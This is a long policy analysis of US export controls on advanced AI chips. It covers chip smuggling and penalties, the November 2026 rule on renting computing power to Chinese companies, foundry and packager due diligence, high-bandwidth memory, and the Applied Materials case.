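In a March 2026 letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee, senators argued that Nvidia's due diligence duties "cannot be waived or outsourced". They doubted that Nvidia could police direct sales to China after failing to stop the alleged diversion through Southeast Asia. In October, Dent (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* that US officials had highlighted gaps in Nvidia's due diligence over smuggling.

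Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, answered such criticism in written testimony to senators in December. He said a global team evaluates sales and looks for red flags. He also said Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board had set up a committee to oversee export controls. However, the new posts don't show whether the earlier checks were adequate.

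Nvidia has also tightened its customer checks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* relays a *Financial Times* report that Nvidia sent out field inspectors, called customers to check that they were genuine and cut its list of authorized clients by more than half. The size of the cut suggests that the earlier vetting was too loose, though it doesn't show that the companies Nvidia dropped were smugglers.

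Huang told the hearing that Nvidia decided to stop selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because of what happened on visits to Megaspeed's data centers. He said the company seemed not to want Nvidia's staff to see inside "some of the boxes", Mollman reports. BIS treats evasiveness as a red flag, and a seller that cannot resolve its concerns is supposed to stop selling. Nvidia did stop, but its liability for earlier sales would depend on what its employees knew at the time.

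The legal test for knowledge covers awareness of a high probability of diversion, and it can include what other employees knew, so Huang's statement that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips doesn't settle whether Nvidia knew. The gap between Megaspeed's capacity and its imports is relevant evidence, but someone would have to show that Nvidia's staff saw the gap and disregarded it, which no court has found.

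### What a violation can cost

The maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also take away a company's right to export. For a foreign reseller, the Entity List may be a worse threat than a fine, and BIS warns that it can list foreign companies for some conduct that breaks no rule.

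For AI chips, the limit based on the transaction's value almost always determines the maximum penalty. At about $25,000 per H100, the chips in an eight-chip server cost $200,000, so the maximum penalty is twice that, or $400,000. BIS imposed a $252 million penalty on Applied Materials, twice the $126 million value of the chipmaking equipment in the case, according to Fortune (2026).

The deterrence condition introduced earlier is *pF > G*: the chance of a penalty times its size must exceed the gain. For a shipment worth *V*, the maximum fine is 2*V*. If the smuggler's profit is a share *m* of the shipment's value, the condition becomes 2*pV* > *mV*, or *m* < 2*p*. Diversion therefore pays on average once the resale premium, after the smuggler's costs, is more than twice the chance of a penalty. For a $10 million shipment:

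| Chance of the maximum fine | Expected fine | Premium above which diversion pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 million | 20% |
| 25% | $5 million | 50% |
| 80% | $16 million | 160% |

These percentages are the low, middle and high detection rates in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. The chance of a fine must be lower, because Epoch counted schemes as detected even if only a newspaper had exposed them. If one in three detected schemes led to the maximum fine, a 25 percent detection rate would mean about an 8 percent chance of that fine, and diversion would be profitable at a premium of 17 percent.

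The calculation leaves out prison, which may deter a company's executives more than any fine on the company. It also assumes one violation per shipment, though prosecutors often find several. On the other hand, a shell company can go bankrupt instead of paying the fine.

Recent reports allege that chip-smuggling investigations were impeded or halted inside the Commerce Department, which may also make penalties less likely. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) quotes an insider's claim that cases "died inside Commerce", after which department investigators turned to the FBI. According to a *New York Times* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), investigators had spent months on a Singaporean company suspected of smuggling when their work suddenly stopped. If these allegations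 are true, a company's political connections can affect the outcome as much as the evidence does.

### A cost of doing business?

David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February 2026 that companies too often treat its penalties as "a mere cost of doing business". Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026) describes the changes BIS wants in response.

The complaint is only partly right. A company that expected to be fined twice its sales would not make them, because its profit cannot exceed the sales themselves. Penalties can be a tolerable cost only if they are unlikely, much smaller than the maximum, or years away. Cadence's violations took place between 2015 and 2020, and its case ended in July 2025. Fortune counted nearly $420 million in BIS penalties and forfeitures in the year to May 2026 over semiconductor technology smuggled to China, 60 percent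 of it from Applied Materials. The total is less than the $510 million of Super Micro servers that allegedly went to China within a few weeks.

Peters asked Congress to raise the $374,000 limit to match the $1.2 million limit for arms exports. This would change little for AI chips, because twice the transaction's value already exceeds $1.2 million for any shipment worth more than $600,000, or about three eight-chip servers. It would matter more for violations involving small transactions.

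BIS also wants ten years instead of five to bring a case. That would help more against well-hidden schemes, because a violation from 2024 could otherwise be too old to pursue after 2029. Both changes were still requests in April 2026.

Whistleblower rewards would instead raise the chance that violators are caught. In June 2025, CNAS proposed paying informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty, as a Securities and Exchange Commission program does, and protecting them from retaliation. On a penalty the size of Applied Materials', the reward would be $25 million to $76 million. CNAS also wanted Congress to let private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf. The main precedent is the False Claims Act. Such suits brought in about 90 percent of the $2.2 billion that the government recovered under the act in 2022, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip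 Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say*.

Whistleblower rewards suit chip smuggling because large schemes involve many people who could report them. In the Super Micro case, someone had to set out thousands of replica servers, and a warehouse worker might have known more than the company's compliance team. The CNAS program would need an act of Congress, but the Justice Department already has a pilot program of whistleblower awards. It extended the pilot in May 2025 to corporate sanctions offenses and to trade, tariff and customs fraud, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*. The new categories don't include export controls by name, though they may cover a smuggler who lies to customs.

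### How much checking is enough?

The knowledge standard is useful because it can cover schemes nobody foresaw. A seller had reason to question a real estate company's order for 400 AI processors even without a BIS ban on sales to real estate companies.

This flexibility creates uncertainty for honest companies. Mayer Brown warned that the 2025 guidance could lead to an "onerous and uncertain process". BIS calls its red flags "non-exhaustive", and no set number of checks guarantees that a seller has done enough. A small distributor with a new customer in Thailand may turn away a legitimate business or spend weeks investigating it, while a less careful competitor makes the sale. A careless seller can also use the uncertainty to argue that it never understood how suspicious the order was.

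BIS could reduce the problem by making a few of the recommended checks compulsory. It could require every seller of a large order to record the installation address, identify the buyer's ultimate parent and obtain proof of the site's power supply from the utility. The knowledge standard would still apply to anything else the seller noticed. Smugglers would learn the minimum requirements, but some would be expensive to meet, since a 14-megawatt data center costs many millions of dollars and a website only a few. Only smugglers with a real data center could still pass, though paperwork cannot show whether the chips are still inside it.

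## Chinese companies outside China: foreign subsidiaries and rented computing power

A buyer can keep every chip in the declared building and still use them all for a company in China. A server of eight H100s in Johor, Malaysia, might belong to a Malaysian bank, to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company, or to a local operator that rents it by the hour to a customer in Shenzhen. The shipping papers show the same destination in all three cases, so a rule about shipments to China treats them alike. To tell them apart, the seller has to find out who owns the buyer and who the buyer's customers are. American law has dealt with ownership since November 2023, but with rental only since November 2026.

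*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites reports that China could be renting 670,000 H100-equivalents, and calculates that this would raise the country's access to advanced AI computing by about 60 percent. The 60 percent figure implies that China has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents without the rentals. Epoch AI's figures imply nearly 2 million at the end of 2025, in which case the same rentals would add only about a third. The 670,000 happens to be very close to Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips, but the rented chips are in addition to the smuggled ones, and most of the renting was lawful.

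### The May 2026 statement

On May 31, 2026, BIS told exporters that they need a license to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company operates. BIS presented this as a reminder of the 2023 requirement. The November rule also describes the requirement as already existing.

Exporters had some reason to be unsure. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added a worldwide license requirement to the EAR and restated some older BIS guidance. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster says this made it unclear whether the restated guidance was still valid.

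The legality of past sales depends on whether the 2023 license requirement ever lapsed. If it applied throughout, a company that sold chips without a license to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany in early 2026 broke the law, even if it misunderstood the rules. If the requirement had lapsed, the sale was legal, and later guidance could not make it illegal.

Officials have also described the law on renting in different ways. When Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a bill on remote access in December 2025, they said the export control statute did not explicitly address it (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). BIS's opinions from 2009 and 2014 support them. Yet the November rule makes what Morrison Foerster calls "contestable" claims about data centers that were already serving Chinese companies. BIS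 would have trouble punishing a company for relying on the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

### What the November rule requires

The interim final rule (RIN 0694-AK50) took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS normally writes the EAR, but it announced that this rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

Its main provision is a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will be used in a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. Their subsidiaries count too. The provision covers chips, servers and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. BIS reviews license applications case by case, so the rule does not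 ban these exports outright.

The rule applies based on where the customer has its headquarters, so it can cover a data center in Frankfurt or Johor. Some press coverage got this wrong. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes restrictions on data centers in countries under an arms embargo.

The license requirement seems to apply to all the advanced chips going into such a data center, including those the Chinese customer will never use. Suppose an operator rents 1,000 H100s to a company in Shenzhen and then orders another 500 for a German carmaker. If the new chips are going into the same data center, the order needs a license. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider serving their Chinese customers separately from everyone else. That would also make the Chinese customers' use easier to audit.

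The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or posts that a shopping site or social network shows its users. BIS says these don't pose the same threat to national security. But the exemption is as hard to check as a "no military use" condition, because to decide whether it applies, an operator has to inspect a social media company's work or trust the company's description of it.

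The rule also covers data centers that take on Chinese customers later. If an operator buys chips for European customers and a year later starts renting more than the limit to a Chinese company, the operator (or whoever makes the transfer) then needs a license, even if it had no part in the original export. The license requirement therefore falls on a company that knows how much it is renting out. BIS can treat the new rental as an in-country transfer even though the chips don't move.

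Data centers that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they must stop the service or "face future export restrictions". The legal basis for this requirement is weaker, because continuing a rental that began in 2025 involves no new shipment and no change of user. BIS is threatening to cut off the operator's future supply, which is a serious threat to a cloud company that replaces its chips every few years but a much weaker one to an operator that has all the chips it wants.

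### How much computing power is 12,000,000 TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 (its speed multiplied by the bit length of its calculations), so the limit is roughly 760 H100s:

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760*

Using the more exact TPP of 15,824 per H100, the limit of 12,000,000 allows a data center to provide Chinese companies with up to 758 H100s. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the maximum is about 333 chips. In servers of eight chips, that is about 95 servers of H100s or 42 of B200s.

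This limit is low for AI training. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for its V3 model would be 2.7 times the limit. However, the limit applies to the computing power available at one time, so a customer can make up for a smaller cluster by using it for longer. With 758 of the same chips, DeepSeek's calculations would have taken about 2.7 times as long.

The rule adds together "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the limit by dividing one cluster between two buildings. But computing power at unlinked sites is not added together, so the total depends heavily on how the customer arranges its rentals:

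| Arrangement | TPP that counts toward the limit | H100s the customer has in total | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s at one site | 15.8 million | 1,000 | Yes |
| 500 at each of two linked sites | 15.8 million | 1,000 | Yes |
| 500 at each of two unlinked sites | 7.9 million at each | 1,000 | No |
| 700 at each of ten unlinked sites | 11.1 million at each | 7,000 | No |

In the last row, the customer has more than nine times the computing power the limit allows at one site. If ten different companies run the sites, each may be unaware of the others.

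Spreading the chips across ten sites makes training one large model slow, because the connections between sites are much slower than those inside a cluster. Running a finished model is much easier to divide, since each site can hold its own copy and serve its own share of the users. The limit therefore hinders large training runs more than it hinders the use of models, though BIS gives both as reasons for the rule. Dividing up all the reported rentals, which total 670,000 H100-equivalents, would take almost 900 unlinked sites.

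BIS's descriptions of the rule also leave unclear whether a data center has to add its Chinese customers together. The summary refers to computing power supplied to "companies", while the longer explanation refers to "an entity". Suppose a data center has 20 unrelated Chinese customers, each renting 100 H100s. Together they use 31.6 million TPP, well over the limit, but each uses only 1.6 million. If the limit applied to each customer separately, one data center could lawfully rent thousands of chips to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on both the threshold and how computing power is added up.

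BIS could deal with unlinked sites by requiring every operator to report rentals to Chinese companies above a much lower level, such as 1,000,000 TPP, or about 63 H100s. It could then add up each customer's rentals across all the operators. Operators would have to report far more, and BIS would still miss any customer that rented under another company's name.

### What the seller has to know

Under the 12,000,000 TPP limit, a seller needs a license only if it has "knowledge" that the data center will exceed the limit. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that this will happen.

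Suppose Nvidia sells 2,000 H100s to a data center in Frankfurt. Nvidia needs a license if the operator says that a Shenzhen company will rent 1,000 of them, but not if the company will rent 700 and there are no other Chinese customers. If the operator plausibly says that all its customers are European and then rents 1,000 chips to the Shenzhen company six months later, Nvidia has done nothing wrong, but the operator needs a license. The hardest case is an operator that won't say who its customers are, which is a red flag under BIS's 2025 guidance.

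The rule also requires data centers and exporters to perform "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control of their customers. This is necessary because a company can rent computing power far more easily than it can smuggle a server. A front company needs an account and a way to pay, but no warehouse or shipping agent. The rule covers indirect access too, so an operator can't ignore a reseller's customers. But the more resellers there are between the operator and a customer, the harder it is to prove that the operator knew about that customer.

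Together, the numerical threshold and the knowledge test make it fairly clear to honest companies whether they need a license, once they know who their customers are. They also let a small data center rent 50 chips to a Chinese university without applying for one. But an operator can measure 12,000,000 TPP precisely and still assign it to the wrong company if its information about who is renting is wrong.

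### Licenses for five more countries

The rule separately requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who the data center's customers are. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Megaspeed is in Singapore, and prosecutors have charged people with planning to send chips to China through Thailand. C4ADS traced shipments through India, among other countries, but India isn't one of the five. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Advisor.

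A destination rule is easier for sellers to follow, because they know what country is on the order even if they don't know who will rent the chips. BIS can also examine the sale before the chips leave. But every buyer in a covered country needs a license, including a Brazilian hospital with no connection to China.

The rule exempts companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, as long as the seller reports the transaction. This gives an American cloud company in Johor an advantage over a nearby Malaysian competitor, which has to apply for a license. BIS has more power over the American company because US courts can reach its assets and executives. But having a US headquarters doesn't guarantee that a company will comply, since the chips in Operation Gatekeeper went through a company in Texas.

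The exclusion applies only to the five-country requirement. If the American company's data center in Johor rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, the limit of 12,000,000 TPP still applies.

BIS also warns governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and that it may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. The warning gives Malaysia, for example, a reason to help investigate conduct that may not be a crime under Malaysian law.

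### Auditing rented computing power

To check what a data center has rented out, an auditor can estimate the provisioned computing, the total amount of calculation it has supplied to a customer:

*operations supplied = peak speed × utilization × time × number of chips*

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that chips actually reach. It is usually well below 100 percent, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) and uses them at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Together, the chips would perform about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

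A customer over the limit can still perform fewer total operations than one with a smaller cluster. If another customer rented 2,800 H100s for one week at the same utilization, it would have 44 million TPP, well over the limit, but would perform less than a third as many operations as the first customer. Under a rule based on totals, the first customer's 700 chips would be the greater concern. The two measures are useful together because a limit on chips at one time is easier to check, while a total shows whether a customer is training something large on a small cluster.

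The auditor would need a record for each part of the formula:

| Part of the formula | Record | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | Inventory of chip models | Published specifications |
| Number of chips | Serial numbers, and which chips each customer could use | Delivery records and a visit to the site |
| Time | Start and end of each rental | Invoices and bank payments |
| Utilization | The operator's monitoring logs | Electricity use |

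Utilization is the hardest figure to verify, because the operator produces the logs. In the first example, 30 percent utilization would give 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations and 50 percent would give 2.7 × 10²⁴. An auditor who didn't trust the logs could assume 100 percent and get a ceiling of 5.4 × 10²⁴. Electricity use offers a rough check, since 700 busy H100s draw about 1 megawatt with their servers and cooling. If the meter showed nearly a megawatt while the logs showed mostly idle chips, the auditor would have reason to question the logs.

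The auditor also needs to know each customer's ultimate parent, to combine accounts that belong to the same group, and how the operator's sites are connected, to decide which count as linked. None of these records shows what the customer was calculating. This protects honest customers' secrets, but an operator relying on the exemption for recommender systems would need other evidence.

### The case for and against the rule

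The main argument for the rule is that computing power is useful wherever the chips are. If a Chinese company can train the same model on rented chips in Johor as on its own chips in Beijing, a control that covers only the chips in Beijing seems arbitrary. The argument is strongest if the aim is to limit how much computing power China has, and weaker if the aim is to keep chips out of weapons laboratories, which would probably hesitate to run secret work on a foreign company's machines.

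But if the rule makes renting too difficult, some customers may turn to smuggled chips, which are harder to count and cut off. Case-by-case review could reduce this risk if BIS approved ordinary commercial rentals, but BIS has not yet had time to build a record of decisions.

i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected to an earlier proposal that would have required American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. It argued that the proposal defined the covered services incoherently, gave too little guidance on what would count as an adequate program and ignored how much customer information providers can obtain. The last objection also applies to the November rule, because an operator that sells through resellers may never deal with the final user. The first is less of a problem there, because the rule's threshold in TPP excludes nearly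 everyone who rents a server for a website or a small business.

BIS also issued the rule without first asking for public comment. Johnson notes that making it an "interim final" rule let the department skip much of the usual process, and that the department relied on its authority under the 2018 export control statute. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect and four weeks before existing services need a license. An operator that disputes how BIS adds up linked sites may therefore have to apply for a license or give up a customer before BIS answers.

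The rule raises the question of how far an export law can regulate a service. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* says the rule considerably narrows, but does not entirely overturn, BIS's position that remote access isn't an export. BIS still regulates the movement of chips, and makes the license depend on what the data center will do with them. This is a reasonable use of BIS's power over end uses when the chips have not yet shipped. However, the rule doesn't seem to cover a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s in Virginia. BIS describes the control as covering overseas data centers, and a delivery from California to Virginia is neither an export nor a transfer within a foreign country.

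### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle the question by giving BIS direct authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS require licenses for remote access and punish violations, as it already does for exports. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it was awaiting action, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. In June, the advocacy group FDD Action was still urging support for the House and Senate versions in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

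The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would cover any foreign person's access over a network to any item under US export jurisdiction, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the item's use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The user and the item need only be in different places, so the bill would reach a data center in Virginia. It would also cover access that a company allows through negligence, a lower standard than knowledge, but would leave the test for criminal liability unchanged. The Commerce Secretary would have to tell two congressional committees about planned rules, including their likely economic effects, but would not need the committees' approval.

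The Senate version is much narrower. According to IAPS, it covers only items on the Commerce Control List and only users connected to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea. It also covers only "infrastructure as a service", in which a customer rents machines and runs its own software on them. IAPS recommends adding managed platforms, where the provider runs more of the software, because the same customer could train the same model there.

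The House text also appears to cover finished software used over the internet. That could give BIS authority over who may use an American AI model, a much larger power than control over rented chips. The question has already come up in a letter, described by IAPS, in which the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it needed a license to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on existing controls on military-intelligence uses, and IAPS says it was unclear whether those controls cover someone who uses a model online without receiving its weights.

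## Chip plants, memory and chipmaking machines

A Chinese company that cannot import American AI chips or rent them abroad can design its own chip and have a foreign plant make it, or buy the memory and machines needed to make chips in China. A diverted chipmaking machine can do more lasting damage than a diverted server, because it helps make new chips for as long as it runs.

### Ordering chips through a front

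Since 2020, TSMC has needed a US license to make advanced chips for Huawei. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found a chip made by TSMC. TSMC had produced a matching design for the Chinese design company Sophgo, which it then stopped supplying. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, but BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, cites the case as an example of how Chinese companies exploit shell companies and intermediary design firms.

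Diversion through a contract chip plant doesn't require smuggling. The plant makes chips to its customers' designs and may not be able to tell what they are for. BIS found that contracts could prohibit plants from analyzing a customer's design file, and that even the file may not reveal how well the chip will perform. The plant also may not see the finished product. It makes *dies*, the individual pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, and a separate packaging firm may later join a die to other dies or to high-bandwidth memory. The resulting package can exceed the American performance limits even if the die raised no concern when it left the plant.

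Until 2025, BIS relied on a red flag under which a plant was supposed to investigate any order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors, which the red flag didn't cover, could also exceed the limits. A customer could order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packager turn it into something more powerful.

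### Reversing the burden of proof

The Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025 instead starts from suspicion. It covers logic chips (chips that calculate rather than store data) made with a process of 16/14 nanometers or finer, or with transistors that are not flat. That includes modern phone and laptop processors as well as AI chips. When a plant or packager exports such a chip, the law presumes that it is a controlled AI chip for data centers. The exporter must then follow the license rules for AI chips, unless someone BIS trusts vouches for the chip in one of three ways:

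| Who vouches | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| The designer | BIS has approved the designer, or the designer qualifies as "authorized" |
| The plant | The plant packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that its transistor count is below the limit |
| The packager | BIS has approved the packager, which attests that the transistor count is below the limit |

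BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm, and 24 packagers. "Authorized" designers were companies from Taiwan or allied countries, with no Chinese parent, that agreed to give the plant information about themselves. The plant sends this information to BIS every quarter, along with the names and quantities of the chips it sold them. Since April 13, 2026, a designer has counted as authorized only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying.

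The presumption requires a plant with no evidence about a chip to get a license, whereas under the old system it could usually ship the chip. A vetted company now has to vouch for the chip, so a front customer can no longer get by with only a plausible description. Very few plants can make advanced chips, so BIS can collect a great deal of information from a handful of companies.

This hurts honest designers. CSIS notes that a plant may be unable to export a chip well below the performance limits simply because nobody eligible will attest to the chip's performance. CSIS also doubts that BIS has the capacity to enforce the duties it has created.

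### Measuring the transistor count

BIS chose the transistor count because someone other than the designer can check it. Nobody literally counts the transistors. The rule uses an estimate for each die:

*approximated transistor count = transistors the process can fit per square millimeter × area of the die*

The packager then adds up the transistors on all the dies in the package. The limit is 30 billion. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

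If a process can fit 100 million transistors into a square millimeter, a package reaches the limit of 30 billion transistors at 300 square millimeters of silicon. A die the size of Nvidia's H100, at 814 square millimeters, would count as 81 billion. Two dies of 200 square millimeters would pass if packaged separately, but in one package they would count as 40 billion and fail.

Under this rule, a private company, the packager, checks the transistor count by measuring the dies, which it can do without understanding the design. The packager has some reason to be lenient, because a customer whose chip fails the check may take its business elsewhere. But a false attestation is risky, because a laboratory could open a package and repeat the measurement, and BIS can remove the packager from the approved list.

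The transistor count is only a proxy for performance, so it can miss a controlled chip. A quarter-size H100 would have about 203 square millimeters of silicon and count as 20 billion transistors, which is below the transistor limit, but its performance density would exceed the legal limit. It would still need a license wherever an H100 does, because an attestation removes the presumption but not the underlying control. In practice, though, a plant with a valid attestation has less reason to check further. BIS considers it "very unlikely" that a chip below the transistor limit is an advanced AI chip.

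The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) raised several practical problems. The most serious is that a plant needs the packager's attestation before it ships the dies, when the packager has no finished package to examine and can attest only to the planned design. BIS could fix this by requiring a second attestation after packaging, when the packager can compare the product with the plan.

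The association also asked BIS not to count "dummy" transistors, non-working structures that manufacturers add to keep each layer of the chip even. That would be fairer to some designers but would weaken the check. The formula depends on the area of the die, so a packager would need the designer's own data to subtract the dummies, and BIS introduced the count to avoid relying on that data.

The association also asked for an exemption for prototypes, which plants often make by putting several customers' designs on one wafer. It suggested a limit of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per end user for each production run. Six hundred dies would be too few to train a leading AI model, but one buyer can get around a per-user limit by setting up several companies, as with the small-order exception in the AI Diffusion Rule.

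### Fewer ways out since November 2026

An accurate transistor count shows how large a chip is, but not who will receive it. CSIS pointed out that Chinese designers could not become approved or authorized, and suggested that they use approved packagers outside China. A Chinese-owned designer in Singapore could do the same. If it kept each chip just under the transistor limit, the packager could truthfully attest to the count.

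The November 2026 rule closed this route. The Korean trade journalist 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that attestations by plants and packagers no longer count for two groups of designers. The first group is designers that are located, or have a parent company, in China, Russia and other countries that BIS restricts over national security, missile technology or arms embargoes. The second is designers in the five countries, including Malaysia, where the same rule now requires a license for AI chips. Designers in both groups can now overcome the presumption only through approved or authorized status. BIS says the change gives the government "critical oversight" of such companies when they use advanced plants in third countries.

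A Malaysian start-up can still apply for approval, and BIS will examine its ownership and record. A designer headquartered in China cannot apply, so a plant making even an ordinary phone processor for it must treat the processor as an AI chip. Small designers had been the main users of the closed routes, according to 이, and Korean industry expects to lose business because six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean.

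The new rule relies more on vetting the designer and less on measuring the chip. That makes sense if Chinese companies were splitting designs to stay under the limit, but it brings back the problem of hidden ownership. A front company in Taiwan that hid its Chinese parent could still use a packager's attestation.

### High-bandwidth memory

A company that has its processors made through a front company still needs memory that can supply them with data fast enough. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which they sell as small stacks of memory dies. A buyer could order stacks for a permitted product, use some of them and send the rest to China. The large diversion cases described earlier involved finished chips and servers, so they provide little evidence of how often this happens.

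Memory stacks are easy to count, so an auditor could compare the number that enter a packaging plant with the number of processors that leave it. Suppose a packager receives 60,000 stacks, enough for 10,000 processors that use six each. If 5 percent fail during packaging, it will ship 9,500, and the other 3,000 stacks should be in the scrap. But the failure rate is uncertain. If the true rate were 3 percent, the packager could claim 5 percent and divert 1,200 stacks, enough for another 200 processors. An auditor could limit this by inspecting the scrap before the packager destroys it.

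China can also try to make the memory itself, so the United States restricts machines for advanced memory plants. The December 2024 rule counted ordinary working memory (DRAM) as advanced if each memory cell was smaller than 0.0019 square micrometers (Holland & Knight, 2024). BIS took that figure from an industry roadmap, but real plants made the same generation of memory with somewhat larger cells, so some of the plants BIS wanted to restrict fell outside the definition. Six weeks later, BIS raised the figure to 0.0026 and added dies with more than 3,000 "through-silicon vias", the vertical connections that make stacked memory possible. A laboratory can check both features under a microscope.

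### What an inspector could establish in a chip plant

American controls on chipmaking machines depend partly on what the buyer will make. An exporter needs a license if it knows that a machine will help produce "advanced-node" chips in China. For logic chips, that again means chips made at 16/14 nanometers or smaller, or with transistors that are not flat. Plants that make only older chips face fewer restrictions. A license exception in the December 2024 rule permits limited exports to less advanced plants under strict conditions, according to Squire Patton Boggs.

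Many machines can be used to make both advanced and older chips, which complicates the controls. An ion implanter, for example, fires charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity, a step almost every kind of chip needs. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, offers processes from 350 nanometers down to 7. Between 2016 and 2020 it bought 180 machines from the American company Applied Materials for about $1.4 billion. Most needed no license, and many are still running. Buyers can also upgrade older machines. In January 2025 BIS began to control parts and software that allow certain lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, to print finer features or align layers more precisely.

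An inspector with full access could count a good deal, but the counts have limits:

| What to check | How to check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Machines installed | Compare serial numbers with the suppliers' deliveries | Which chips each machine works on |
| Wafers started | Compare production records with purchases of blank wafers | Which generation of chip is on each wafer |
| Chips shipped | Compare shipping records with output and open some packages | Whether the named customer is a front |
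| Memory stacks | Compare deliveries with finished processors and scrap | Whether the reported failure rate is true |
| Generation of chip | Examine finished wafers in a laboratory | Which machines made them, and whether the plant hid other wafers |

Production records can help narrow down what a plant is making on machines used for both older and advanced chips. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant declares 30,000 wafers of older chips a month and that each wafer goes through an implanter 30 times. Its implanters should record 900,000 passes. If they record a million, the extra 100,000 could come from test wafers or repeated steps, or from 2,000 undeclared wafers of advanced chips that need 50 passes each. That many wafers can hold about 120,000 dies the size of an H100, before defects.

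If a plant may legally make both advanced and less advanced chips, counting wafers won't reveal a violation when normal variation in the plant's records is large enough to hide a useful number of advanced wafers. The inspector also has to decide which machines made which chips, and the main evidence is the plant's own software. A better license condition would forbid advanced production anywhere in the building, so that one advanced wafer would prove a violation, whichever machines had handled it. Such inspections are untested as a way to enforce these controls, and they would need the Chinese government's consent.

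Rules that restrict the buyer do not depend on chip generations. SMIC has been on the Entity List since December 18, 2020, so a seller needs to know only whether its customer is SMIC or a listed subsidiary. The weakness is that a company may also have unlisted affiliates. Applied Materials continued to ship to unlisted affiliates of SMIC.

### Applied Materials and the route through South Korea

The largest 2026 penalty over sales to SMIC involved an openly named customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) describes 54 illegal shipments of ion implanting equipment between March 2021 and June 2022, and two attempted shipments, together worth about $126 million.

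Applied Materials had made this equipment in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped it directly to China. In the spring of 2020, expecting new restrictions, its trade compliance group began to discuss moving part of the work to South Korea. On September 25, BIS told the company it needed a license to sell such equipment to SMIC. The next day a manager wrote that staff needed to "go into hyper drive" on the Korean plan.

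Under the new process, workers in Massachusetts partly built each machine and sent it to South Korea with nearly all the parts needed to finish it. Workers there assembled and tested it, and a Korean subsidiary shipped it to SMIC. The outer enclosure came separately from Singapore. The company's compliance software blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff overrode it when a machine passed a checklist for "substantial transformation". That test comes from customs law, and BIS concluded that the machines had remained American.

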